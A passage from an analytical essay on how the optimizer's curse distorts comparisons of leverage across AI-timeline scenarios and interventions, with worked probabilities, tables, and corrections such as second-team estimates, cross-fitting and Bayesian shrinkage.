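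An analyst who has looked at only one scenario, short timelines, guesses that its leverage is 3. The guess is equally likely to be correct or to be an overestimate of a true leverage of 1. The geometric mean of 1 and 3 is about 1.7, so the analyst should expect a leverage of about 1.7, even though the guessing method is unbiased.

Although the guesses for a given true leverage average out to the truth, the possible true values for a given guess don't average out to that guess, because the analyst also knows something about which values of leverage are common. Rasmusen (1992) makes a similar point about managers who measure the value of a project. Under certain conditions, their best estimate lies between what they expected beforehand and what they measured. The Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse adjusts the estimate for every option in this way before anyone chooses.

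Regression also raises low estimates. In the same example, a guess of 1 could be correct, or it could be an underestimate of a scenario with a leverage of 3, so the analyst should again expect 1.7. The optimizer's curse applies only to the highest estimate, which is too high on average. It holds for any set of true values, whereas the analyst can't calculate how far an estimate should regress without knowing how leverage varies between scenarios.

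### Optimism and motivated reasoning

Executives may blame their project evaluators for optimism even when the evaluations are unbiased, according to *The Optimizer's and Winner's Curses*, a conference abstract from the operations research society INFORMS. Many people would likewise explain an inflated estimate more simply, by saying that whoever made it was too optimistic. Rasmusen cites a survey in which 80% of respondents thought that the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were overstated. Of those, 37% thought that this was intentional and 36% attributed it to inexperience.

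Forecasters do seem to be too optimistic. Linder reviewed 35 studies, published between 1954 and 2002, of forecasts for capital projects and concluded that over-optimism appears to be a relevant problem. But it is hard to measure how much of a shortfall comes from optimism when the only results available are from projects a company went ahead with. Brown's argument implies that those projects will fall short even if the forecasts were unbiased. To separate the two explanations, one would need to know how the rejected projects would have turned out, or at least adjust for the company having chosen the projects that looked best.

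Averaging many people's guesses removes noise but not a bias they share. In the leverage example, suppose the researcher guessed 3 for short timelines because they had already left another career to work on them and wanted the move to have been worthwhile. The guesses of many people in the same position would average about 3. If the researcher's guess of 3 was instead due only to noise, the guesses of many equally well-informed people would average 1.

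Optimism that inflates every scenario's leverage equally adds to the disappointment without changing the ranking. If the researcher's guesses are all 1.5 times too high, and also noisy by a factor of 3, the highest-ranked of three equally leveraged scenarios will look about 3.8 times as leveraged as it is. Optimism about only one scenario is more harmful because it can change which scenario ranks highest.

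To distinguish noise from bias, a second group could estimate all three scenarios without seeing the original guesses. If the first guesses were only noisy, the estimate for short timelines would tend to fall from 3 toward 1, and the estimate for long timelines to rise from one third toward 1. If the first researcher was biased in favor of short timelines and the other two guesses were sound, only the estimate for short timelines would fall. A second group that shared the researcher's bias would produce another high estimate for short timelines, so the test works only if the two groups have different biases.

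## When the error leads people to neglect probable scenarios

A scenario can have an inflated leverage estimate and still be the right one to prepare for. Suppose three scenarios are equally likely, their true leverage differs by a factor of about 4.7 from one to the next, and guesses are typically off by a factor of 3. By Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, people will choose the best of the three 83% of the time, although their estimate of the chosen scenario's leverage will be about 1.5 times too high on average.

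Some people make a stronger claim, which is that the optimizer's curse also draws effort away from probable scenarios. An improbable scenario can come first only if its leverage estimate is high enough to make up for its low probability, and an overestimate is one way to get such a figure. The argument has three premises:

1. Leverage guesses contain more error than probabilities do.
2. The errors in leverage guesses are unrelated to the probabilities, so people are as likely to overestimate an improbable scenario as a probable one.
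3. People put their effort where the score is highest.

If all three hold and people haven't already lowered their estimates to allow for error, they will rank improbable scenarios first more often than they should.

### How often the probable scenario loses

Suppose a 50% scenario and a 20% scenario have the same true leverage. The 50% scenario is the right choice, with a true score of 0.5 against 0.2. But people have only guesses of the leverage, each typically off by a factor of 3 (σ = 1.10 on the natural log scale).

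The 20% scenario comes first if its leverage estimate is more than 2.5 times as high as the other one. Since the true values are equal, this happens when its error exceeds the other's by more than 0.92, the natural logarithm of 2.5. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of 1.10 × √2 = 1.55, so 0.92 is 0.59 standard deviations above the average. The difference is normally distributed, so the 20% scenario comes first about 28% of the time.

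The same method works for less likely scenarios. To outrank the 50% scenario, a 10% scenario needs a leverage estimate five times as high, which happens about 15% of the time. With several competing scenarios, the calculation has to average over every possible error in the leverage estimate for the 50% scenario.

| Rivals of the 50% scenario | Estimated advantage a rival needs | Chance that a rival comes first | Average loss |
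|---|---|---|---|
| One 20% scenario | 2.5 times | 28% | 17% |
| One 10% scenario | 5 times | 15% | 12% |
| Two 10% scenarios | 5 times | 24% | 19% |
| Five 10% scenarios | 5 times | 40% | 32% |

The last column shows the average share of the best available score that people lose. Someone who wrongly prepares for the 20% scenario gets 0.2 instead of 0.5, a loss of 60%. This happens 28% of the time, so the average loss is about 17%.

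These figures depend heavily on the noise. If guesses are typically off by a factor of 2 instead of 3, the 20% scenario comes first 17% of the time instead of 28%.

### Cutting the future into more scenarios

Each of five 10% scenarios would rank above the 50% scenario only 15% of the time, but one large overestimate of leverage is enough to put a 10% scenario ahead. The chance that at least one of the five ranks above the 50% scenario is 40%. This is less than five times 15% because all five are compared with the same leverage guess for the 50% scenario, and when that guess is far too low, several of them rank above it at once.

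Dividing the less likely futures into narrower scenarios creates more alternatives to the most likely future. Someone might divide short timelines by which company is ahead, then by whether its government has intervened. Each scenario gets its own leverage estimate, so there are more chances of a large overestimate. But each scenario is also less probable, so its leverage must be overestimated by more for it to rank above the most likely future.

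Which effect is stronger depends on how noisy the guesses are. Suppose the 20% scenario is split into two 10% scenarios with independent errors. If guesses are typically off by a factor of 3, the chance of wrongly passing over the 50% scenario falls from 28% to 24%. At a factor of 4 it stays at 32%, and at a factor of 10 it rises from 39% to 46%. So splitting a scenario makes a wrong choice more likely only if the guesses are very rough.

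But people also lose more by a wrong choice when the pieces are small. In the factor-of-3 case, the average loss rises from 17% to 19% even though people make the mistake less often. The loss is much larger when the whole other half of the future is cut up. If that half were a single 50% scenario with the same true leverage, it would come first half the time, and people would lose nothing by choosing it. When it is cut into five, one of the pieces comes first 40% of the time, and people who choose that piece give up 80% of the score they could have had.

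People also tend to give the pieces too much probability. Psychologists have found that when people judge several mutually exclusive possibilities one at a time, their answers often add up to more than 100%. If someone gave each of the five pieces a probability of 15% instead of 10%, the chance that one of them beats the 50% scenario would rise from 40% to 52%.

On the other hand, estimates for pieces of the same future share many of their errors, so five guesses may amount to only two or three independent ones. A strategy that works in several pieces should also get credit for their combined probability. If the same safety research would help whichever company is ahead, there is no reason to score each company's lead as a separate scenario.

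### Whether probabilities are any more reliable

One objection to the argument's first premise is that probabilities are rough guesses too. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Some of that movement came from new evidence rather than noise. METR had released a new version of its measure of how long a task AI systems can handle, and new models had continued a fast trend. A forecast can be as good as the evidence allowed and still change when more evidence arrives. Noise, in Smith and Winkler's sense, is the gap between a forecast and what the forecaster would conclude after unlimited analysis. The clearest sign of it is a forecast that changes when the forecaster reconsiders the same evidence.

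The forecasters also did some of that. The AI Futures Project gives further analysis of data it already had as one reason for the change. Kokotajlo also decided that an Automated Coder needs to handle tasks that take people one year, rather than three, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a separate comparison of the two forecasters' views, the AI Futures Project attributes much of the disagreement that their model's explicit parameters don't capture to "a pure vibes-level difference". In its next update, by contrast, the group moved its dates only slightly earlier and reported feeling somewhat more confident.

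Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. In its *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, partly because models were stronger than he had expected. He also called his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable". In the week before publishing, he had moved a moderate amount back toward longer timelines after thinking about it a bit.

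A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update had a similar experience. The commenter first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, but after looking more closely at the numbers found their views were close to Lifland's. The change came mostly from more careful thought.

Changes like these can matter as much as errors in leverage. Suppose Greenblatt compared automation by the end of 2028 with a single scenario for everything later. At a probability of 15%, the early scenario needs 85/15 = 5.7 times the leverage of the later one to take priority. At 26%, the more exact figure he gives for full automation, it needs only 2.8 times.

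Informed people also disagree with one another. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%, while Anthropic was predicting it would arrive by then. Anthropic's prediction was imprecise, but if it meant a probability of at least 50%, the two estimates differed by a factor of eight or more.

Still, guesses about leverage are probably worse than guesses about probability. A scenario with a true probability of 50% can't have its probability overestimated by more than a factor of two, but leverage has no upper limit. Forecasters also eventually get feedback on their probabilities, whereas nobody can measure leverage. Guessed multiples can be far off even for things people can measure. Greenblatt had expected AI systems to handle software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's test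 suite if the tasks were easy to check. He now thinks the multiple is around 20, five times his earlier guess, and that it could be well above 100.

The argument also holds without its first premise. An error in a scenario's probability changes its score just as an error in its leverage does, and the two errors add on a logarithmic scale. If the probability of the 20% scenario is typically off by a factor of 2, on top of the errors in leverage, the chance that it wrongly beats the 50% scenario rises from 28% to 30%. The increase is small because the leverage errors are larger.

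When probability estimates are noisy, people may not know which scenario they are neglecting. Someone who gives a scenario a 20% chance, when a complete analysis would give it 60%, would be right to prepare for it, but would think they were neglecting the probable scenario.

### Errors that depend on the scenario

There are reasons to doubt the second premise, that errors in leverage estimates are unrelated to probability. People probably spend more time on scenarios they think are likely, and notice more ways to help in them. They could then underestimate the leverage of improbable scenarios because they have hardly looked for opportunities there. If this led them to underestimate the leverage of the 20% scenario by a factor of 1.5, the chance that they wrongly rank it first would fall from 28% to 20%.

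People could instead overestimate the leverage of improbable scenarios, since such a scenario often gets onto the list only because someone has argued that people could achieve a lot in it. If this selection made the leverage of the 20% scenario look 1.5 times too high, the chance would rise from 28% to 37%. I don't know which tendency is stronger. But to bring the chance down to 5%, people would have to underestimate the improbable scenario's leverage by a factor of about five, which seems like a lot.

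Errors that both scenarios share cancel out, so wrong choices are less common. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two leverage errors, the 20% scenario wrongly ranks first 20% of the time rather than 28%.

People have probably thought less carefully about improbable scenarios, so their guesses about them are likely to be noisier. The extra noise makes little difference when there are only two scenarios. For example, if the guess for the 50% scenario is typically off by a factor of 2 and the guess for the 20% scenario by a factor of 5, the chance of a wrong choice is 30%. The noise matters more when a person compares many estimates without knowing which ones are reliable.

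### When the highest estimate is a bad sign

If all estimates are equally noisy and their errors follow a bell curve, a higher estimate always means higher expected leverage. This can fail when some estimates are much less reliable than others. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, studied a case in which performance depends partly on ability and partly on a process that reinforces early success. Where reinforcement is strong, a little early luck can lead to great success, so performance is a poor guide to ability. The most extreme performances tend to come from these cases, so top performers can be less able, on average, than the people just below them.

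Liu later found a similar pattern in pop music. Among 8,297 acts in the US Billboard charts from 1980 to 2008, those with a top-20 hit tended to do worse with their next single than those that had reached positions 22 to 30.

For example, suppose each scenario's true leverage is either 1 or 3, with equal probability. Half of the guesses come from careful people, who are always right, and half from people who pick 1, 3 or 10 at random. A reader who can't tell the two groups apart sees a guess of 3 for one scenario and 10 for another.

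- The guess of 3 has a 60% chance of coming from a careful person, in which case the true leverage is 3. Otherwise the leverage averages 2. The expected leverage is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6.
- The guess of 10 must come from someone guessing at random, so the expected leverage is 2.

If the scenarios are equally likely, it is better to prepare for the one with the lower estimate. This problem is worse than the ordinary optimizer's curse, in which the highest of several equally noisy estimates is too high but still belongs to the best choice.

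Rare but enormous errors have a similar effect. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms, each with a skill of 0 or 1 and a fixed amount of luck. In every period, new firms replaced the 10% with the lowest performance (skill plus luck). When luck followed a bell curve, the share of highly skilled firms kept rising. When luck followed a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common, the share rose at first and then fell back toward its initial 50%.

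This happens because extreme performance is more likely to come from extreme luck than from skill when luck has a long-tailed distribution. In their long-tailed case, a firm with a performance of 2 has a 71% chance of being highly skilled, while a firm with a performance of 10 has only a 55% chance. If luck followed a bell curve, the chances would be 82% and almost 100%.

The decline happened only because each firm's luck lasted. When Denrell and colleagues drew new luck for every firm in every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising even with the long-tailed distribution, because a firm had to pass many separate tests to survive. Leverage estimates are closer to the case of lasting luck. Nobody observes a scenario's true leverage, so an early overestimate can survive for years as people repeat it.

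How far this applies to AI scenarios depends on how much the guesses vary in reliability, which nobody has measured. Readers who can tell which guesses are unreliable can discount them individually, but this is difficult with an anonymous median, such as the multiple of 3 from the Coefficient Giving survey.

### Whether effort follows the score

The third premise may be a better description of how people think they should decide than of how they do decide. If people mostly allocate effort by probability, as Delaney's complaint suggests, errors in their leverage estimates can't divert much effort from the probable scenario.

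A weaker form of the argument still holds, because errors in leverage estimates can shift people's effort even if they don't put all of it into the top scenario. In tlevin's DIAL distribution, the leverage multiples moved the period after 2036 from the largest share to the smallest. If the four periods truly had equal leverage, errors alone would have caused that change.

The harm also depends on whether people make their own guesses. If a thousand people each guessed the leverage of the 50% and 20% scenarios independently, about 280 would wrongly prepare for the 20% scenario. This might do little harm, since extra people usually achieve less when many others are already working on the same thing. If all thousand relied on the same published estimates, there would be a 28% chance that they would all neglect the 50% scenario. The second case may be more realistic, because few leverage figures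 have been published.

### When the improbable scenario really is better

So far, the scenarios have had equal true leverage, so choosing an improbable one is always a mistake. If the 20% scenario truly has five times the leverage of the 50% scenario, its true score is 1.0 against 0.5, and people should prepare for it. They will not if errors shrink its estimated leverage from 5 times that of the 50% scenario to less than 2.5 times. With guesses typically off by a factor of 3, this happens about 33% of the time.

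Each of these misses loses half of the best available score, so the average loss is about 16%. That is close to the 17% loss when the two scenarios have equal leverage and people wrongly prepare for the less likely one. Someone who responded to the optimizer's curse by always preparing for the most probable scenario would avoid the 17% loss when leverage is equal but lose 50% in the other case.

So it matters how often the true leverage of two scenarios differs that much, which depends on the spread of true leverage, τ. Suppose each scenario's true leverage comes from the same bell curve on the logarithmic scale, whatever its probability, and guesses are again off by a factor of 3.

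| Genuine spread (τ), as a factor | How often the 20% scenario is truly the better choice | People wrongly prepare for the 20% scenario | People wrongly prepare for the 50% scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no spread) | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 26% | 2% |
| 3 | 28% | 14% | 8% |
| 9 | 38% | 8% | 7% |

Neglecting the probable scenario is much more common than the opposite mistake when the genuine spread is small relative to the noise. At a spread of 1.5, people make it about eleven times as often. When the spread is as large as the noise, they make it less than twice as often, and when the spread is much larger, the two mistakes are about equally common.

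Wrongly choosing the improbable scenario is the more common mistake in every row. The 20% scenario is the better choice only if the leverage ratio is above 2.5, and estimated ratios exceed 2.5 more often than true ratios do because noise spreads them out. So an estimated ratio only slightly above 2.5 isn't enough to justify choosing the 20% scenario. But the table assumes that improbable scenarios don't have systematically higher leverage. If they do, people will miss good improbable scenarios more often than in the table.

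It isn't clear which row describes AI timelines. Taylor's estimates of the value of the future differ by a factor of less than two between dates, which would suggest a small spread if nothing else varied. But how much people could reduce takeover risk may vary much more, and neither she nor MacAskill estimated it.

### Why the curse doesn't favor short or long timelines

Noise in leverage estimates favors whichever scenarios a person considers improbable, and people disagree about which ones those are. The calculation does not depend on dates, so it is not an argument against preparing for short timelines in particular, although people often defend that choice by saying that short timelines are unlikely but high-leverage.

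The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. Someone who shares that view has reason to doubt a high estimate of the leverage of short timelines, because they are the improbable scenario. But if someone believes Anthropic's prediction that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027, short timelines are the probable scenario. Noise in their leverage estimates would then lead them to prepare too often for 2035 or 2045, perhaps because they think the AI safety community will be larger by then or the future will be worth more.

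The error can also reverse direction for the same person. Suppose someone raises their probability of short timelines from 20% to 60% after seeing new models, but doesn't change their leverage guesses. Noise in those guesses used to lead them to favor short timelines, and now it leads them to neglect short timelines.

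## How choosing the best intervention inside each scenario adds a second error

The calculations so far used a single leverage estimate for each scenario. But a scenario has leverage only relative to a strategy, and people who can choose their strategy usually have the best one in mind. When a funder says that short timelines have three times the leverage of medium ones, they are probably comparing the most promising grant they can think of in each scenario. If so, they have already picked the highest of several noisy estimates in each scenario before they compare the scenarios.

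In Forethought's note, for example, MacAskill and Taylor suggest preparing for short timelines by investing in the current leading AI companies and writing detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready to use. For longer timelines, they suggest outreach to students, support for candidates for junior political offices, and building up AI safety work in China. They don't estimate the leverage of these five interventions. Suppose someone did, the five were equally good, and the estimates were typically off by a factor of 3. The best-looking of the two for short timelines would seem 1.9 times as good as it is, and the best-looking of the three for longer timelines 2.5 times. Longer timelines would seem to have about a third more leverage because there is one more intervention to choose from.

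People who can do only one kind of work mostly avoid this error, since they have just one estimate per scenario. It matters more for funders, who can choose among many grants.

### Gelman's decision tree

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, discussed a closely related problem in a July 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*. A reader had pointed him to *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal's introduction to the subject, and it reminded him of a paper he and two colleagues had written independently of Smith and Winkler.

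*Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (Rogard, Gelman and Lu, 2007) uses the example of choosing between two methods of teaching mathematics. Each school district can use only one method, and which one works better varies by district. Researchers test both methods on a sample of students in every district. They want to pick the better method for each district and to predict the national average score if every district used its better method.

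The problem forms a tree. Its branches lead to the districts, which statisticians call strata, and each district has a choice between two options with uncertain payoffs. The value of the tree is

sum over strata of (weight of the stratum × payoff of its best option).

If we estimate this by taking the higher of the two test averages in each district and then averaging over districts, the result is too high, because the higher of two noisy averages tends to be an overestimate. Averaging over many districts doesn't remove the error, because it tends to be upward in each one.

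Gelman stresses that the districts may still be choosing sensibly, and that the problem is the overly optimistic prediction of the national score.

In the AI version of the tree, scenarios replace districts, scenario probabilities replace district weights, and interventions replace teaching methods. The tree's value is what people could expect to achieve if they waited to learn which scenario they were in and then carried out the best intervention for it.

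Gelman averages over districts because nobody chooses which district to be in. People who rank scenarios do choose which one to prepare for, so an overestimate that did no harm inside a scenario can lead them to choose badly.

Rogard and colleagues point out that choosing the best intervention in each scenario, and then the scenario with the highest score, is the same as choosing the highest score from one long list of interventions. Someone who thinks they are comparing two scenarios may be comparing twelve interventions.

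The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. A common method estimates a situation's value as the highest estimate among the actions available there. According to *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025), these overestimates spread backward to the estimates for earlier actions and can create a feedback loop.

### When one scenario has the longer list

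Suppose people have considered two interventions in one scenario and ten in another. All twelve have a true leverage of 1, and the guesses have independent errors of a factor of 3. The best-looking intervention will typically seem 1.9 times too good in the first scenario and 5.4 times too good in the second. The second scenario therefore seems to have about 2.9 times the leverage of the first, although they are equal. If the two scenarios are equally likely, people will prefer the second 10 times out of 12, because each of the twelve guesses is equally likely to be the highest.

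The advantage can also outweigh a difference in probability. When the 50% and 20% scenarios from before again had equal true leverage and each got a single guess, the 20% scenario wrongly came first 28% of the time.

| Interventions considered in the 50% scenario | Interventions considered in the 20% scenario | Chance that the 20% scenario wrongly comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 28% |
| 10 | 10 | 15% |
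| 10 | 2 | 4% |
| 2 | 10 | 56% |

Considering many interventions does little harm if each scenario has the same number. With ten interventions in each scenario, the highest estimates in both are far too high, but by similar amounts, and people choose the wrong scenario less often than with one intervention in each. But when people have thought of ten interventions for the 20% scenario and only two for the 50% scenario, they neglect the more probable scenario more often than not.

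This error tends to favor the scenario with the longer list of interventions, which isn't always the improbable one. If people spend most of their planning time on the future they expect, the probable scenario will have the longer list, and they will rarely rank the improbable one first, even when they should. The error favors the improbable scenario if a small group of enthusiasts has worked out many ways to help in it. The error can also grow over time, since a scenario that seems to have high leverage will attract more planners, who will add to its list. Going from ten interventions to twenty would raise the typical overstatement from 5.4 times to 7.8 times.

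In practice, the spurious advantage is smaller than 2.9 for two reasons. First, the guesses may be better than assumed. If they are typically off by a factor of 2, the advantage is 2.0. Second, interventions in the same scenario share some errors, such as a misjudgment of how much time people will have to act in 2027, and these don't affect the choice among them. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors within each scenario, the advantage falls from 2.9 to 2.1. But shared errors still affect the comparison between scenarios, so the 20% scenario would wrongly come first about 45% of the time, not much less than 56%.

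The lists can also be longer than they look, because people forget or never mention the ideas they rejected. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), a paper about AI systems that repeatedly test changes to themselves and keep the best, shows how large the resulting error can be. If a change is truly harmful by one standard deviation of the estimation error (σ), and people accept it only if it looks better than no change, the average error among accepted changes is 1.53σ. If leverage guesses are typically off by a factor of 3, an intervention with a third of the baseline's leverage would look, on average, 1.8 times as good as the baseline when it makes the list. Someone reading the list would see that intervention but not the five or so similar ones that people dropped.

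### Whether a longer search finds better interventions

A well-studied scenario may still deserve its higher estimate. Interventions differ in quality, so someone who looks at ten will usually find a better one than someone who looks at two. People who have studied a scenario for longer should also make smaller errors.

The reply is correct about the real gains. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* splits the lead of the best-looking candidate over the average candidate into a real part and a spurious part. If the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, the real share is

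τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ is the genuine spread between the candidates and σ is the noise. The number of candidates changes the size of the lead but not the share of it that is real.

A simulation by titotal agrees with this formula. It compared 30 imaginary charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, using estimates whose errors had a standard deviation of 50. The real share of the variance is therefore 100² / (100² + 50²) = 80%. The top estimate should exceed the average by about 228 lives, and the remaining 20% of that lead, about 46 lives, should be due to error. The median overestimate over ten thousand runs was about 50 lives.

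The next table applies the formula to the two scenarios, one with two interventions and the other with ten. The guesses are off by a factor of 3, and both lists come from equally good pools of possible interventions.

| Genuine spread between interventions, as a factor | Apparent advantage of the scenario with ten | Real advantage | Spurious advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no spread) | 2.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
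| 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 11 | 6.8 | 1.6 |

The apparent advantage is the real one multiplied by the spurious one. If interventions differ as much as the guesses do, the scenario with ten interventions seems to offer 4.5 times as much but really offers 2.1 times as much. If they differ by a factor of 9, most of the apparent advantage is real. Nobody has measured how much AI interventions differ, although the wide disagreement about what individual researchers are worth suggests the differences could be large.

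Even a real advantage may come mostly from people having searched harder for interventions in one scenario. In the table, people could do just as well in the neglected scenario if they came up with eight more ideas for it. Someone who has to act this month should still count the advantage, because the better intervention is available now, but someone with a year to plan should first spend part of it looking for interventions in the neglected scenario. Long timelines leave more time for this search, and MacAskill and Taylor expect that another decade or two of progress might reveal much better opportunities to improve the future.

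The claim about smaller errors is also right, but the errors have to shrink a lot. For the best of ten equally good interventions to look no more inflated than the best of two, the typical error in the longer list would have to fall from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5. Doing this by averaging independent guesses would take seven or eight guesses per intervention. A group that has discussed a scenario for years may have made hundreds of guesses about it, but those guesses influence one another and rest on the same assumptions, so averaging them would reduce the error less.

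### Telling real gains from spurious ones

Rogard and colleagues propose two corrections for their tree. One, the parametric bootstrap, treats the estimates as if they were the truth, calculates how much too high the best one would come out with the same amount of noise added again, and subtracts that amount. The calculation uses simulation or, in simple cases, a formula.

The bootstrap works less well when noise has already created a false gap. Suppose two interventions both have a leverage of 1, but someone guesses 3 for one and 1/3 for the other. The bootstrap treats the ninefold gap as real, so the new noise it adds rarely changes the order, and it lowers the 3 only to about 2.8. If both guesses had been 3, it would have lowered the estimate for the best intervention to about 1.6.

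The other correction is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which moves the estimate for each option in a stratum toward that option's average across all strata. This suits school districts, because every district chooses between the same two methods. AI scenarios often have different interventions, so people would first have to decide which ones are similar enough to share an average.

In simulations with 20 strata and only three observations of each option, both corrections gave less biased estimates of the tree's value than taking the higher average. The Bayesian estimates were no more biased than the bootstrap estimates, and the two were very close. But the Bayesian model didn't always choose the better option more often than the uncorrected method did, especially when the data were noisy and the two options were nearly equal on average.

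A simpler remedy is to use one set of estimates to choose an intervention and a different set to value it. Suppose one team lists the interventions for both scenarios and picks the best-looking one in each. A second team then estimates the leverage of just those two, without seeing the first team's figures. The second team's errors had no influence on the choice, so a longer list doesn't inflate its estimates. In the earlier example, with two interventions in the 50% scenario and ten in the 20% scenario, the chance of wrongly putting the 20% scenario first would fall from 56% to 28%, the same as if each scenario had only one guess. The 28% remains because errors in the second team's estimates can still put the wrong scenario first.

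Statisticians use a similar method, called cross-fitting, on experimental data. They split the data, choose an option with one part and measure it with the other, then swap the parts and average the results. In simulations of online product tests, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found that cross-fitting removed the most bias when the options were equal or nearly equal, while the bootstrap had the smallest average squared error. For ranking scenarios, removing the bias probably matters more if the lists differ greatly in length, because the bias then favors one scenario.

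The second team's estimate may still be lower than what the scenario could offer, since the first team may not have picked the best intervention. *Maxmin Q-learning* says the reinforcement-learning version of this method produces underestimates for this reason. This is not a problem for people who will carry out the chosen intervention, because they need to know what that one will achieve.

A second team's estimate also shows how much of an advantage was real. If interventions truly differ by a factor of 3, the best-looking of ten will seem about 11 times as good as a typical one, and the second team's estimate of that advantage should average about 3.3. If the interventions are all equally good, it should average 1. A second estimate near 11 would suggest that the true spread is much larger than the noise, or that both teams made the same mistake. titotal notes that bad assumptions and arithmetic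 errors inflate the top estimate just as random noise does, so the second team should build its own model where it can.

Planners who can't find a second team can still compare the average estimate on each list, on the logarithmic scale, because a list's length doesn't inflate its average. If the scenario with ten interventions has a much higher best estimate but the same average, its lead comes from having more entries, and some of that lead is probably noise. The comparison is somewhat biased against the longer list, since people tend to think of their best ideas first and the later ones lower the average. Planners can only make this comparison if they keep the estimates for the ideas they rejected.

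## Shrinking leverage estimates toward a common value

Most people who look up a leverage multiple have only one set of figures and a rough idea of how far off those figures might be. Smith and Winkler proposed a correction that they can use if they can also estimate how much the options might really differ. It combines each estimate with a prior, which is what one would believe about a scenario's leverage before seeing the estimate, and gives the prior more weight when the estimate is noisier. Smith and Winkler describe the method as "disciplined skepticism".

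A simple prior for AI scenarios is that they all have the same leverage, give or take some factor. People disagree about whether anyone can justify a particular factor, but the calculation works the same way whatever the factor.

### Deriving the correction

Write x for the natural logarithm of a scenario's true leverage and y for the natural logarithm of its estimated leverage. The correction rests on two assumptions:

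1. Before anyone estimates anything, x follows a bell curve centered on 0, which corresponds to a leverage of 1. Its standard deviation is τ, the genuine spread. Every scenario has the same prior.
2. The estimate y equals x plus an error. The error follows a bell curve centered on 0, with a standard deviation of σ, the noise.

Bayes' rule combines the two. The plausibility of a value of x, once we know y, is proportional to how plausible x was beforehand multiplied by how likely an estimate of y would be if x were true. For bell curves, these two factors are exp(−x²/2τ²) and exp(−(y − x)²/2σ²). Multiplying them adds the exponents, so the most plausible x is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

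x²/τ² + (y − x)²/σ².

The first term penalizes values far from the prior, and the second penalizes values far from the estimate. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero, which happens when x/τ² = (y − x)/σ². Solving for x gives

adjusted log-leverage = B × y, where B = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

B is the shrinkage factor, the same fraction we used to find how much of the best-looking intervention's lead was real. The product of the two curves is also a bell curve, so its peak is its average. Its standard deviation is τ × √(1 − B), which is smaller than τ because the estimate adds information.

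Multiplying a logarithm by B is the same as raising the original number to the power B. Suppose that true leverage typically differs from the common value by a factor of 3 and that estimates are also typically off by a factor of 3. Then τ and σ are equal, B is 0.5, and an estimate of 3 becomes 3^0.5 = 1.7. Low estimates move up, so an estimate of one third becomes 0.58. If true leverage typically differed from the common value by a factor of only 1.5, B would be 0.12 and the estimate of 3 would become 1.14.

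GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) uses the same formula, from an analysis by Dario Amodei. In its example, the prior has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 10. If the error in the estimate also has a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the adjusted value is about 0.1, which is close to the prior average.

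GiveWell also describes how the website BeerAdvocate ranks beers. BeerAdvocate adds ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all with the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review gets 3.78, and a beer with a hundred of them gets 4.88. Similarly, the prior on leverage acts as σ²/τ² extra guesses that the scenario has the common leverage, averaged on the logarithmic scale. If the noise equals the genuine spread, the prior adds one guess of 1, so a single guess of 3 moves halfway back to 1 on that scale, to about 1.7.

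More guesses therefore mean less shrinkage. Four independent guesses that average 3 would give a B of 0.8 and an adjusted leverage of 2.4. But people who guess about AI share many assumptions. If half of the variance of each person's error is common to everyone, B cannot exceed 0.67 however many people guess, and an average guess of 3 cannot give an adjusted leverage above 2.1.

### Why the adjusted estimate doesn't disappoint

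People choosing a scenario know the estimates but not the true values, so they need the average true value across all cases with those estimates.

The adjusted estimate is that average. People choose a scenario on the basis of the estimates, and the average already takes those estimates into account, so it is right on average for every scenario, including the one they choose. The expected disappointment is therefore zero.

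For example, suppose the true leverage of three scenarios has a spread of a factor of 3, and guesses are typically off by a factor of 3. The highest of the three estimates will typically be about 3.7. The true leverage of that scenario will typically be 1.9, which matches the adjusted estimate of 3.7^0.5 = 1.9.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the adjusted estimates also lead to better choices on average. The scenario with the highest adjusted value has the highest average true value, given the estimates, so no other choice based on the same evidence can do better on average.

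Both results depend on the prior being right, as a puzzle in the same post shows. If τ is enormous, B is almost 1 and the adjusted estimates are almost identical to the raw ones, yet only the raw ones are supposed to disappoint. But if true leverage really varied that much, the best scenario would usually be far ahead of the others, people would rarely choose wrongly, and the raw estimates would hardly disappoint either. The adjusted estimates do disappoint when people assume an enormous τ and the scenarios in fact have similar leverage.

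A wrong prior can still remove part of the error. If three scenarios have equal leverage but someone assumes a true spread of a factor of 3, the chosen scenario will look 1.6 times as leveraged as it is, compared with 2.5 times without any correction. Someone who assumes too small a spread will tend to underestimate the chosen scenario's leverage. If the true spread is a factor of 3 and they assume 1.5, they will expect a leverage of about 1.2 and typically get 1.9. They may also pass over a good scenario because they discounted its estimate too heavily.

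### How the correction changes the ranking

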